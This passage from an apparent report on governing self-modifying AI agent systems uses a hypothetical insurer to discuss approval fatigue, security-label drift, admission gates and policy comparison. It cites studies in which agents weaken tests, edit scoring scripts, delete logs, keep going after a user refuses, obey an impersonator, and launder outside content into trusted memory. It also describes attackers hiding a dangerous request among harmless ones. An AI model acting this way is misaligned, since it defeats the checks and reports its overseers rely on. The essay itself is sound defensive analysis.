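Another version required coders to escalate every safety concern to the manager, much as R3 requires alarms, but it did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Agents can escalate only what they notice, and in the plain teams at least one agent found missed sepsis cases in only about 27% of runs. The coders mostly worked on their own modules, and often nobody tested the finished program on real data. Agents in teams that saw missed cases were more likely than a single agent to ignore them, explain them away or leave them to another agent.

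The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, so its job included looking for problems, and it had permission to change any file to fix them. The group chat let agents mention problems but gave none of them the job of looking. The chat helped Mythos Preview by 54 points but did not help Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. The safety lead helped four of the five models on the sepsis task, by 16 to 79 points.

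A statistical analysis supports this explanation for the sepsis task. The average gap between teams and single agents fell from 24 points to 4 after the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered missed cases and tried to fix them. The researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them, so this doesn't prove cause. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and a lead alone barely helped. The case for naming a lead is therefore strong for sepsis but weak for news. The teams also contained no humans, so the experiment measured whether agents fixed problems but not whether they called a person.

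The insurer's fixed core could include the rule "one running agent is responsible for checking the whole claims process." The system would then have to appoint a successor before it dismissed or merged that lead agent. But a lead that could open and change every file, as in the experiment, might break R1. The insurer could instead let its lead pause claims and raise alarms, although Srinivasan and colleagues did not test whether that weaker authority is enough.

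### Approval fatigue

The payment half of R3 relies on a person who reads each request, and people read less carefully when they get many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That could mean that most requests are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

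An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. However, two other studies also found problems with user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve actions one by one accepted 40.3% of those that overreached.

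People approve fewer unsafe requests when the requests give them more context. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe requests looked harmless on their own, such as sending an approved auditor a file that the agent had earlier filled with forbidden data. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a full log. With a statement of the combined effect, drawn from trusted records rather than the agent's own account, they approved 24.2%, although the difference from the full log could be chance. The typical decision took 33 seconds with this statement and 16 with the short description.

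People can check carefully and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

If attention runs out, asking a person about everything can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this by assuming that a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

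r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, half of the dangerous requests after 50, and a fifth after 65. In a simulation with 125 actions, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review.

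This result depends on an assumed curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. Anthropic's testers also got worse with more requests, but they started out far worse than Turan's simulated reviewer, who is perfect when fresh. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one dangerous request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the attack came after 50 harmless actions, it succeeded 40% of the time if the system escalated 88% of routine actions, and never if it escalated 26%.

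*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that sending fewer requests helps only if the important ones are still sent. The insurer's 5,000-euro threshold helps select these, but a storm or a new way of bundling claims could still multiply the number of large payments. The insurer could cap how many payments one person may approve per day and make the rest wait for another named person. A monitor can enforce that cap because it only has to refuse approvals.

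The insurer could also have a classifier check each payment before the human does, with the ability to reject it but not approve it. A rejection should then apply to the whole claim. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach.

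## How can a rule hold as written and fail in its purpose?

A firewall can enforce R2 without error and still protect nothing if the agents decide what counts as "outside". R1 and R3 depend in the same way on the terms "medical record" and "named human". An agent that can change what such a term covers can defeat the rule's purpose without breaking the rule.

The classic example is System Z, which the computer scientist John McLean devised in the 1980s to criticise the most widely accepted security model of the time.

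### The Bell-LaPadula model

That model goes back to Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*. In its developed form, every user, program and file has a level, such as Secret. A state of the system consists mainly of the accesses that are currently open (b), a table of permissions (M) and the levels (f). A state is secure if it meets three conditions:

- No reading up: nobody is reading a file above their own level.
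- No writing down: nobody is writing to a file below their own level. This stops a malicious program from copying a secret into a public file.
- Permission: M allows every open access.

A system is secure if every state it can reach is secure. The model's Basic Security Theorem shows by induction that every later state is secure if the system starts secure and each step opens no forbidden access and closes any access that the new security levels forbid.

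Some people treated this theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) showed that it is no such reason. McLean reversed the second condition, so that programs could copy secrets into public files, and proved the same theorem for the result. The induction works for almost any definition of "secure", so it can't show that the definition is a good one. (McLean added that Bell and LaPadula do not seem to have claimed otherwise.)

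### System Z

McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, then described a system with only one kind of step. Whenever anybody asks for any access to any file, the system

1. lowers every user, program and file to the lowest level,
2. enters the permission in M, and
3. opens the file.

Suppose the insurer's system worked like this, with the levels "ordinary" and "medical", and Outreach asked to read a claimant's medical report.

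| | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach's level | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| The report's level | Medical | Ordinary |
| Permission in M | None | Outreach may read the report |
| Open accesses | None | Outreach is reading the report |
| No reading up | True | True |
| No writing down | True | True |
| M allows every open access | True | True |

Both states pass, and so will every later one, because the model's definition of security only compares Outreach's level with the report's current level. The system therefore counts as secure, even though anyone can read anything after the first request. UC Davis' *Lecture 6, April 10* (2026) works through a similar case and shows that System Z fails if the new access must also be legal under the levels that applied before the request.

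### Was the model wrong?

McLean concluded that an adequate definition of security must restrict the steps between states, not only the states themselves. Under McLean's definition, a step that changes a security level may not change anything else. This excludes System Z, which lowers the levels and opens a file in one step.

Splitting the step in two gets around McLean's repair. The system can lower the report's level while nobody has it open, and Outreach can then open it as an ordinary file. McLean acknowledged that relabelling closed files can lead to breaches and mentioned adding a security officer to the model.

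Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, defended the original model. He argued that models leave things out on purpose, as Newton's model of the planets did, and that this one was meant to cover only three aspects of security. An owner who wants to forbid mass relabelling can add a condition called tranquility, which prevents labels from changing. Bell noted that the 1973 work had included this condition, but McLean had already pointed out that the 1976 version doesn't mention it and has a rule that violates it.

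Bell also described a case where the owner wants mass relabelling. Soldiers carry a computer that must destroy its secrets if the enemy is about to capture it. It overwrites every file and then marks the empty files as unclassified. In the model, this relabelling looks the same as System Z's.

Bell is right that relabelling is not wrong in itself, but McLean's point matters more to an owner. The 1983 edition of the Orange Book all but required a state-based model of this kind for formally verified designs, and said that such verification could effectively protect classified information. Yet System Z meets the model's definition of security while protecting nothing. The soldiers' computer differs from System Z in who ordered the relabelling and what happened to the files beforehand, and the levels in a single state don't contain either fact. A rule therefore also has to specify who may change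 the terms it uses, and when.

### Strong and weak tranquility

Strong tranquility means labels never change while the system runs. It rules out System Z, but it is too rigid for most real work. The insurer's scheme violates it each time Assessor reads a medical report and takes on the medical label.

Weak tranquility lets labels change within policy, but its two common definitions differ on whether System Z satisfies it. The definition in the UC Davis lecture forbids only label changes that violate the conditions on reading and writing. System Z satisfies this definition because both conditions still hold after everything has dropped to the lowest level. Bell's definition forbids any change to a file's label unless someone with the authority to change it explicitly asks. System Z violates this definition because Outreach asked to read a file and had no authority to relabel one.

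The insurer needs Bell's version. If λ(d) is the label of an item d before a step and λ′(d) is its label afterwards, the addition to R1 is

λ(d) ⊑ λ′(d), unless an authorised person has released d.

Labels may then rise automatically, but only a person can lower them. *The Algebra of Security* (McLean, 1988) extended this kind of model to rules that need several people, so the insurer could also require two signatures.

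This condition applies to steps, whereas the earlier invariants described single states. The insurer can turn it back into an ordinary invariant by keeping a record, which the agents can't edit, of each item's original label and any releases. It can then restate R1 in terms of that record: Outreach holds nothing that entered as medical unless a person released it.

### "Medical record", "outside" and "named human"

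Suppose a medical report lists a claimant's dialysis on Tuesdays. Records summarises the file, and a later clean-up of its memory turns one line into the customer preference "No calls on Tuesdays, dialysis." If R1 covers only the medical archive, Outreach may read the preference and learn of the dialysis without breaking the rule as written. Chen and colleagues call the missing source "provenance loss", and the higher standing the text gains from it "safety attribute laundering". They note that checking the wording later can't recover a source the system has discarded.

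This happens easily when models write the memories. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models condense what an agent had read, using prompts that didn't ask them to track sources. In one example, a web page suggests resuming a workflow, and the memory presents this as the user's own habit. For every model, at least 95.8% of the memories in test cases based on AgentDojo gave outside content this kind of false standing. The study was about whether outsiders can gain authority over an agent, not whether secrets leak, but the same loss of source would hide where the dialysis note came from.

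A rule can pass formal checks and still fail in its purpose. *VEPA* (2026) describes guardrails that evolve, with a proof that no two active rules give opposite decisions on the same event. The proof covers events only after software has sorted them into fixed fields. If the software has filed a diagnosis as a preference, the rules will consistently treat it as a preference.

The word "outside" can change meaning when the team changes. Supervisor might invite a garage's agent to join the claims team to speed up repairs. If "outside" means "not on the team", messages to the garage are now internal and R2 no longer covers them, although they still leave the company. Labels can also change as documents move between organisations, even when nobody is trying to get around a rule. According to the textbook chapter *Multilevel Security*, an unclassified American document automatically became "Restricted"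 on arrival in Britain, and "Confidential" when the British sent it back.

The phrase "named human" is no safer. Suppose R3 names the head of claims, and a reorganisation moves that role to a shared account that Supervisor can also use. Large payments still require approval from the head of claims, but an agent can now give it.

A name alone is weak evidence of identity. In a test reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, the agent noticed the impersonation because the researcher's user ID had not changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed orders that only its owner should have given.

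### Ontological crises

An agent's goals can lose their meaning in a similar way, as de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose programmers define a goal as a function that scores each state in the agent's model of the world. If the agent later adopts a different model, the function may no longer apply to anything. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then switch to a model based on quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects.

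De Blanc proposes translating the new states back into the old ones. A function φ gives, for each new state, the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. The agent can then score new states with U ∘ φ, which applies φ first and then U. De Blanc chooses φ, together with a translation in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other as accurately as possible.

In the paper's example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. Its old model of the corridor has four places, and its new one has five. The computed φ matches the new ends to the old ones and splits the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle places. The agent still heads for the right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it becomes impractical for large models.

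The insurer can borrow the idea of translating backwards by having someone ask, for each new category of stored data, which old categories its contents came from. "Customer preference" resembles the middle place in the corridor, because it is partly medical and partly ordinary. If the agent had wanted the second place from the left, U ∘ φ would have given the new middle place a score of about 0.5. A prohibition can't be averaged this way, because outreach either gets the preferences or does not. Under R1, the system therefore has to treat the whole category as medical unless it can separate the entries.

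The comparison fails in two other respects. De Blanc's agent can't plan until it has repaired its goal, so the problem is obvious. R1 can still be applied after the meanings of its terms have drifted, and the drift is easy to miss in a log full of permitted actions. De Blanc's agent also changes its model because the new one is more accurate, whereas selection at the insurer could favour a new category just because it lets more work through.

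The insurer can also keep the definition outside the agents, which an agent alone with its own goal cannot do. The firewall checks addresses, whatever concepts the agents use. De Blanc considers a comparable approach for agents, defining the goal by their raw inputs, which stay the same, but finds it unsatisfactory because inputs are only a stand-in for what people care about, and the agent may manipulate them. An address is also a stand-in, since the company behind a₁ could be sold without any change that the firewall would detect.

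### Rules that are too broad

An owner who worries about drift may write R1 as broadly as possible, so that nothing influenced by a medical record ever leaves the company. Military systems have had rules like this, and *Multilevel Security* describes the same label creep in them. It adds that most real applications need some "trusted subject", a program that is allowed to break the policy. Bell concedes that the original ban on writing down was too simple, and that trouble with a secure Unix prototype led to trusted subjects. Each trusted subject is another part that has to work correctly.

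At the insurer, a very broad R1 could block a letter confirming that a claim has arrived. Staff would soon ask for an exception for "routine letters", and the meaning of "routine" can drift too. A narrower rule that needs no exception might protect more.

A check can also be too broad and too narrow at once. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests on a simulated website, a filter that looked for suspicious wording in memories blocked every legitimate action, yet 30% of attacks succeeded, because a memory's wording was a poor indicator of where it came from.

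### Rules that never apply

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A doesn't happen. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and it is often harmless. The UC Davis lecture points out that the ban on reading up holds vacuously for any access that doesn't involve reading. The payment half of R3 has the same form:

for every payment p, if amount(p) > 5,000, then a named human approved p.

Suppose the agents start settling large claims with repair vouchers, which garages cash later through the accounts department. The claims team no longer makes any payment above 5,000 euros, so R3 still holds, but no human sees a large claim. The alarm half of the rule has the same weakness. If agents stop raising alarms, they still meet the requirement that every alarm reach a human within 30 minutes.

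A simple precaution is to count how often each rule's condition is met. If the insurer used to make 40 large payments a month and makes none after a reorganisation, somebody should find out why. The count should come from the bank's records, since the agents' own categories may have changed.

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) proposes a related measure, the share of proposed changes that the invariants reject. It reports a share of 50% in a preliminary trial, where none of the adopted changes broke an invariant, but says that the question needs a dedicated study. The measure is hard to interpret by itself, because a high share may mean that the rule works as intended or that it is too broad. A share of zero may mean that the agents behave well or that the rule no longer applies to anything.

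### Tying the terms to something fixed

The most direct remedy is to tie each term to an identifier that the agents can't edit.

| Term | Definition that can drift | Fixed identifier | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record | Whatever is in the medical folder | A source label that the system attaches on arrival and passes on to every copy and summary | Medical facts in an ordinary email |
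| Outside | Anyone who is not on the team | Any machine missing from the company's own register | A registered machine that a supplier can also use |
| Named human | A job title or display name | A personal login, on a list that only management can edit | An approver who shares the login |

Xu and colleagues built a version of this for memory. The platform stores the source of each memory in separate fields that the model can't write to. A claim q in a memory then gets no more authority than the least trusted source behind it:

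auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o is a source of q },

unless the platform has recorded a specific release. With correct labels, none of the unauthorised high-risk actions in their tests got through, while actions that a user had confirmed still worked. A wrong label breaks the guarantee. Fixed identifiers are also hard to maintain across several services. Shapira and colleagues note that a permanent user ID would partly solve the impersonation problem on one messaging platform, but that an agent working across many platforms may have no such ID to rely on.

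Definitions will still have to change as the work does. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that nobody can list every kind of action in advance, so customers need to add their own definitions. It recommends keeping every version permanently and recording in each log entry which version applied. An auditor can then see what "medical record" meant on the day a letter went out. The history makes an unannounced change much easier to find, though it won't prevent a bad definition.

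### Testing the meaning

The insurer can also run tests that the system passes only by refusing something. It could plant an invented medical report, have Records summarise it and save a line as a customer preference, and then ask Outreach to mail that line to an outsider. If Outreach sends the letter, R1 has lost its meaning at one of these steps. Engineers test checking software on deliberately broken models for the same reason. The insurer can test a rule's wording in a similar way on paper. The wording is incomplete if it would allow System Z.

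The planted cases should include indirect requests. Shapira and colleagues found that an agent refused to give out a number from an email but, when asked to forward the entire email, sent it with the number and some medical details included. Such tests still catch only failures that somebody has thought of.

Sometimes every label stays the same but agents start to apply a word differently. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) describe one agent telling another to flag "high-risk" cases. If one applies the term broadly and the other narrowly, they follow different policies under the same name. The researchers propose testing both agents on the same cases and allowing a term in important messages only if the agents rarely contradict each other.

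In a simulation with six colour words, the researchers changed how one agent used a word after the test. Disagreement on approved words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Testing again removed the word and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but the average number of approved words fell from 4.4 to 3.5. The test measures only whether the agents agree with each other, so Records and Outreach will pass if they both come to treat dialysis days as a preference. The insurer should therefore compare the agents' answers with answers written by people.

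People also need to reread the rules from time to time. In Bell's account of how a model should be used, an analyst finds the mass-relabelling rule in a design and asks the designer, "Is that what you meant?" *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) suggests that a person do this systematically, by following the main object through its whole life and checking at each change of state whether the rules block every step that should be forbidden. At the insurer, that object would be a claim, followed from arrival to archiving.

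The reader should also compare R1 with a sample of sent letters drawn from all outgoing mail, because a sample of items labelled "medical" would never include the dialysis note. But reading is slow, and a small sample can easily miss rare failures. If one letter in 10,000 contains medical data, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including one.

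## How can a proposed change be checked before it is adopted?

The firewall that enforces R2 checks actions against a list of addresses as they happen, but an agent will eventually propose changing that list. The insurer therefore also needs an admission gate, a check that a proposed change must pass before it becomes part of the running system.

### The gate as an algorithm

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, define such a gate for agents that revise their own rules for making decisions. The same steps work for any change to a version pᵥ:

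1. Propose: the agents suggest edits, and a program combines them into a candidate c.
2. Test: a fixed check, Inv, examines c and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. Adopt or keep: pᵥ₊₁ = c if Inv(c) = 1, and pᵥ₊₁ = pᵥ otherwise.

If the first version passes Inv, then by induction every later version does too. The agents can propose any number of bad changes, and the insurer loses only a possible improvement with each rejection.

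But this induction only shows that every version passes the check. For the rules themselves to hold, the insurer also needs

Inv(c) = 1 ⇒ no run of c breaks R1, R2 or R3,

and real checks differ greatly in how close they come to this.

The gate must also test exactly what will run. If Outreach's new tool loads its instructions from a shared folder every morning, an agent could edit the folder after the test, and the tool would then run on untested instructions. To prevent this, the insurer can require a candidate to be a fixed copy that includes everything it loads, and run only that copy.

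Many existing gates check whether a change is useful, not whether it keeps the rules. The gate in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* requires that new code runs during the tests and that performance on a separate set of tasks does not fall. In an experiment on fixing software bugs, an optimiser changed the four modules of a harness one at a time, and the gate accepted three of the changes. It rejected a higher limit on the number of steps, which improved performance on the 12 development tasks but reduced it on the 8 validation tasks and used too much text.

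On 40 new tasks, the gated harness solved 16, while a harness rewritten without a gate solved 17 and used almost ten times as much text. The gated search needed 100 trial runs, and the ungated one needed 24. So a gate can reduce performance only slightly, but this one would have accepted a change that leaked data if the scores did not drop. The insurer needs a separate check for its rules, and a change should have to pass both that check and the gate.

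### Keeping the gate out of reach

If agents can edit the gate that approves changes, a change can pass by weakening the gate. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* reports that self-improving agents often weakened tests, suppressed error codes or edited scoring scripts when they had write access to those files. Agents in commercial coding tools could also change or delete their own logs. Selection on test scores rewards such tampering even if no agent intends to cheat.

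The insurer should therefore keep several things where the agents can't write to them:

- the check, and the code that acts on its verdict;
- the tests, some of which the agents shouldn't be able to read either, because a search can produce a program that just looks up the answers to the visible tests;
- the logs, which people need in order to find out later what a change did;
- the archive of old versions.

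An archived version may have passed a looser check than the current one. If the insurer tightens R1 in June, it should retest the May version before going back to it. Step 3 of the algorithm has the same weakness, since keeping pᵥ is safe only if pᵥ passes the current check.

An instruction to leave the tests alone cannot replace blocking access to them. In the same bug-fixing experiment, one optimiser could only add written rules, and its first rule forbade the agent from finishing with untested work. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, the agent finished with untested work 6 times, compared with 3 times before the rule was added. The increase could be due to chance, but the rule clearly didn't prevent the behaviour. When code blocked the agent from finishing with untested work, it never did so on those tasks.

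### A bank's experiment with a gate

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, of the Spanish bank Santander, tried their gate on six modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. The modules evaluated six proposed designs for Byzantine consensus protocols, which let a group of computers agree even if some of them fail or send false messages. Each module had its own speciality, such as simplicity, cost or the quality of proofs.

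All six designs already met four hard constraints. They had to work whenever fewer than a third of the computers were faulty, keep the number of messages within a limit, come with arguments for safety and liveness, and be explained in at most 500 words. The experiment varied only how the modules combined their judgements.

| Way of combining judgements | Designs accepted (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Any module can veto | 0 |
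| Average score must reach 0.6 | 6 |
| Version 1, designed by the modules | 2 |
| Version 2, after one revision | 3 |

Version 1 rejected a design if every module rated another at least as highly and at least one rated the other higher. It also rejected a design that any module scored far below its favourite. Each remaining design needed enough support within a limited number of rounds, with no specific technical objection left unresolved. The revision changed settings, such as how far below a favourite a design could score. Adopting it required a check of the invariants, a written record, a way to return to version 1, and votes from four of the six modules, and five voted for it.

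The paper reports a 50% increase in accepted designs "while preserving all declared invariants". The increase amounts to one design, and the claim about invariants is weaker than it sounds. The most important invariant says that a protocol may accept only designs that meet the hard constraints:

accepted designs ⊆ designs that meet the constraints.

All six designs met the constraints, so this invariant was again vacuously true, and no protocol could have broken it. Even averaging, which accepted every design, satisfied it.

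Adding bad designs wouldn't have tested the revision gate either, because the set-up removes them before they reach the protocol. This is good engineering, and it resembles the insurer's firewall, but it protects the constraint whatever the gate does. The other invariants required complete records, a decision in finite time and reversible changes. These could have failed, and the researchers checked them with tests and inspection rather than proof.

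The study also covered only one run and one revision, with no attacker, and the gate never had to stop a bad change. It shows that a gate of this kind can be built, which is all it claims. A better test would plant revisions that should fail, such as one that removes the limit on rounds, and count how many get through.

The vote is also weak protection, because the modules that voted had proposed the changes themselves. If giving Outreach the medical folder would speed up everyone's work, the insurer's agents might approve it unanimously.

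### Tightening alone, loosening only with a person

In the runtime Antahkarana, a model's proposal can become a real action only if a control component approves it and issues the single-use token that the action needs. Soni writes the tests for each new feature before the feature itself, runs the whole set on every change, and deliberately introduces failures.

The system may also propose changes to its own policy, under several restrictions:

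- The format for proposals can express only policy rules, such as thresholds and blocked categories. A proposal has no way to refer to the tests or the component that judges it.
- Each proposal comes with a prediction of its effect on recorded cases. If the measured effect differs, the system closes the proposal.
- A program works out whether the change makes the policy stricter or looser, whatever the proposer says about it.
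- A stricter policy that passes the tests can take effect automatically. A looser one always waits for a person.

To see why this helps, let Aᵥ be the set of actions that version v allows. Every unattended change satisfies Aᵥ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵥ, so after n such changes

Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ A₀.

If A₀ had no connections outside the two addresses in R2, Aₙ has none either. In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered its risk-score threshold for sending notifications from 0.80 to 0.59, and the change took effect without human involvement. Under this rule, the Santander revision would have had to wait for a person, because version 2 accepted everything version 1 had accepted, plus one more design.

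One-way tightening doesn't protect the alarm half of R3. Suppose an agent proposes blocking all calls to phone numbers outside the office. The set of allowed actions shrinks, so the change counts as tightening, but the person on duty at home no longer hears about alarms. The gate therefore needs a floor as well as a ceiling:

L ⊆ Aᵥ ⊆ B,

where L contains the actions that must always remain possible, such as placing an alarm call, and B is the effect ceiling. A lower notification threshold can also do harm if it sends people more messages than they can read. And because an unattended system can only get stricter, the owner will eventually lose useful work unless a person loosens something.

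Changes that improve the system's abilities go through a further gate. They must show a verified gain on outside tests, survive attack tests, and be reversible in one step. The gate also does not rely only on old tests, because the system could have learned to pass them. In one run on real hardware, a small model improved from 20% to 70% on held-out questions. The gate rejected one candidate that had only made the model more confident and another that had made it less accurate.

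### What the 291 states leave unproved

Soni checked the token rule and two other invariants in all 291 states of the model, and all three held. Soni also deliberately broke the model once for each invariant.

| Invariant | Deliberate fault | Steps to the shortest violation |
|---|---|---|
| No action without a matching token | A way around the control component | 4 |
| No action after a supervisor pauses or stops an agent | The agent carries on | 8 |
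| No token works twice | The agent reuses a token | 5 |

The broken versions are useful because a faulty checker might report that everything is safe. This checker caught all three, so it can detect at least these faults.

The check still leaves much about the running code unproved. It misses any fault that needs more agents or steps than the model contains. The model also omits the learned part that scores risk. If that part rates a dangerous payment as harmless, the control component issues a valid token, and all three invariants still hold.

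The model may also differ from the code, and replaying recorded runs through the model catches a bypass only if a recorded run used it. The paper reports that the model accepted one million synthetic runs that followed the rules. This shows that the model permits legal behaviour, but it is little evidence of whether the real code ever breaks the rules. At the insurer, a tool that opens its own network connection would escape notice if the model left out such connections and no recorded run had used one.

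The original invariants kept passing as the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests, but Soni says the fundamental limitation of these results is that they are self-graded. The results also don't prove that the next release will pass.

### Comparing an old access rule with a new one

For access rules, the insurer can do better than testing examples, because software can compare every request that two versions of a rule would allow. Amazon built a tool called Zelkova for this purpose. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain that it turns a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A request is allowed if at least one "allow" statement covers it and no "deny" statement does:

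allowed = (allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …).

A program called an SMT solver then looks for a request that satisfies

New ∧ ¬Old,

meaning that the new policy allows it and the old one does not. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the new policy gives nobody additional access.

Suppose the two addresses in R2 are called mail-north and mail-south, and an agent proposes to tidy the list by replacing both with the pattern "mail-*", where the star stands for any text. It also adds a ban on mail-test, an old test server. For a destination d, the check goes as follows:

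1. Old(d) is: d = mail-north ∨ d = mail-south.
2. New(d) is: d begins with "mail-" ∧ d ≠ mail-test.
3. The solver looks for a d that satisfies New(d) ∧ ¬Old(d).
4. It finds one, for instance mail-x. The new rule allows a connection that the old rule forbade, so the gate rejects the change.

This change could easily have passed a test suite, because both listed addresses still work, the test server is blocked, and so is an obviously wrong address such as web-shop. But an attacker who can register the name mail-x would have a route out of the company.

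Running the comparison in both directions gives four possible verdicts.

| Proposed rule | New access | Lost access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same addresses in another order | None | None | Equivalent |
| mail-north only | None | mail-south | Less permissive |
| Both addresses and mail-west | mail-west | None | More permissive |
| mail-north and mail-west | mail-west | mail-south | Incomparable |

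The incomparable case deserves attention because the number of allowed addresses stays the same. A gate that only counted addresses would miss it.

AWS offers customers this kind of comparison. *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the old policy lets users start and stop only the machines tagged with their own names. The new policy omits that condition, so it fails the check. A related check looks for particular dangerous permissions, such as permission to switch off an audit log. The insurer could use this second check to protect the gate's records.

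The same guide compares new policies with a fixed reference policy that sets the maximum permissions. This suits the insurer better than comparing each version with the last. If Outreach gives up mail-south for a month and then needs it again, a comparison with last month's rule would flag new access, although R2 has always allowed that address. A comparison with the fixed ceiling B would allow it and still reject mail-x. The ceiling helps only if agents can't edit the reference policy and a failed check stops the change. In AWS's example, a failed check on a proposed change produces a comment, while the later deployment stage runs only after the checks succeed.

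Patterns can make these questions very hard in the worst case, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. If it runs out of time or can't handle part of a policy, it returns "unknown". A gate has to count "unknown" as a failed check, or an agent could get a bad rule adopted by making it too complicated to check.

### Cedar, and the limits of policy comparison

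AWS's product for checking agents' tool calls uses Cedar, a newer AWS policy language. According to *Cedar* (2024), its designers kept the language simple enough for comparisons to be both sound and complete. If the tool finds no new access, there is none (soundness), and if it reports new access, some real request would get it (completeness). Zelkova is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms.

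AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example of how easily a harmless-looking rewrite can change a policy. A photo service lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this rule into three shorter ones, including a ban on viewing private photos. Comparing the two versions shows that the new one is stricter, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. A gate with one-way tightening would have adopted this mistake automatically because it was stricter. At the insurer, the check against the floor L must catch this kind of mistake when it affects the alarm line.

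Errors can also disable a rule. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error during a decision. Suppose the insurer bans connections to any machine whose owner is not on a list, and one machine has no owner recorded. If looking up the owner causes an error, the ban has no effect on that machine, and a broader rule may allow the connection. Cedar can catch many such errors in advance by checking policies against a description of the data, and its comparison tools account for errors.

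Policies also need to be checked together, because their combined effect may not be clear from any one of them. In an example from Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, the policy on a folder of photos lets in another company's account but names none of its users. That company's administrator then gives one user, Ace, access to the folder. The folder's policy alone does not seem to let Ace in, but the two policies together do. The researchers built a model of the whole decision process to handle such cases and tested it against the real system. The corner cases they found led AWS to change its documentation.

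The talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably more than the problem needs. That may be true when people write a few simple policies and have no reason to look for gaps in the check. A self-modifying system is a harder case because it may propose thousands of changes, and selection favours any that pass the check and give it useful access.

Policy comparison can check much less than testing can, though. It works because access policies have no loops and use a limited set of conditions, so the insurer can't use it to compare two prompts or two programs in an ordinary language. It also covers only what the policies express. It can show that Outreach still writes to the same two addresses, but not whether a letter contains a diagnosis.

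### What each kind of check can miss, and what it costs

Tools that compare policies can themselves have faults, and Amazon has put a lot of work into ruling these out for Cedar. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five Cedar analyses, including policy comparison, with proofs of soundness and completeness checked in the proof assistant Lean. The supporting proofs took 505 hours, compared with 158 hours for the models they cover. Writing them exposed subtle bugs in the translation from policies to formulas. After that, writing and proving all five analyses took one working day. Extending the proofs to new language features took between a few minutes and eight days.

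Even here, the proof doesn't cover everything that runs. It assumes the solver is correct, and the analysis service used in production is a separate version written in Rust. Amazon runs random tests every day to compare the service's answers with those of the proved version. *How We Built Cedar* discusses the alternative of writing the whole system in Lean and proving the deployed code equivalent to the model. The team chose random testing as a compromise between assurance, ease of development and maintenance.

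| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The candidate behaved well in the cases tried | Rare or unforeseen cases | 100 trial runs to screen four changes to a harness |
| Exhaustive check of a small model | No sequence of steps in the model breaks the rule | Larger systems, learned parts, differences from the code | Seconds per check in Soni's runtime, plus upkeep of the model |
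| Policy comparison | No request gains access under the policies compared | Message contents, and routes that the policies don't cover | Under 160 milliseconds for 99% of Zelkova's questions |
| Proof | The theorem holds in every case it covers | False assumptions and code outside the theorem | 505 hours for the Cedar proofs |

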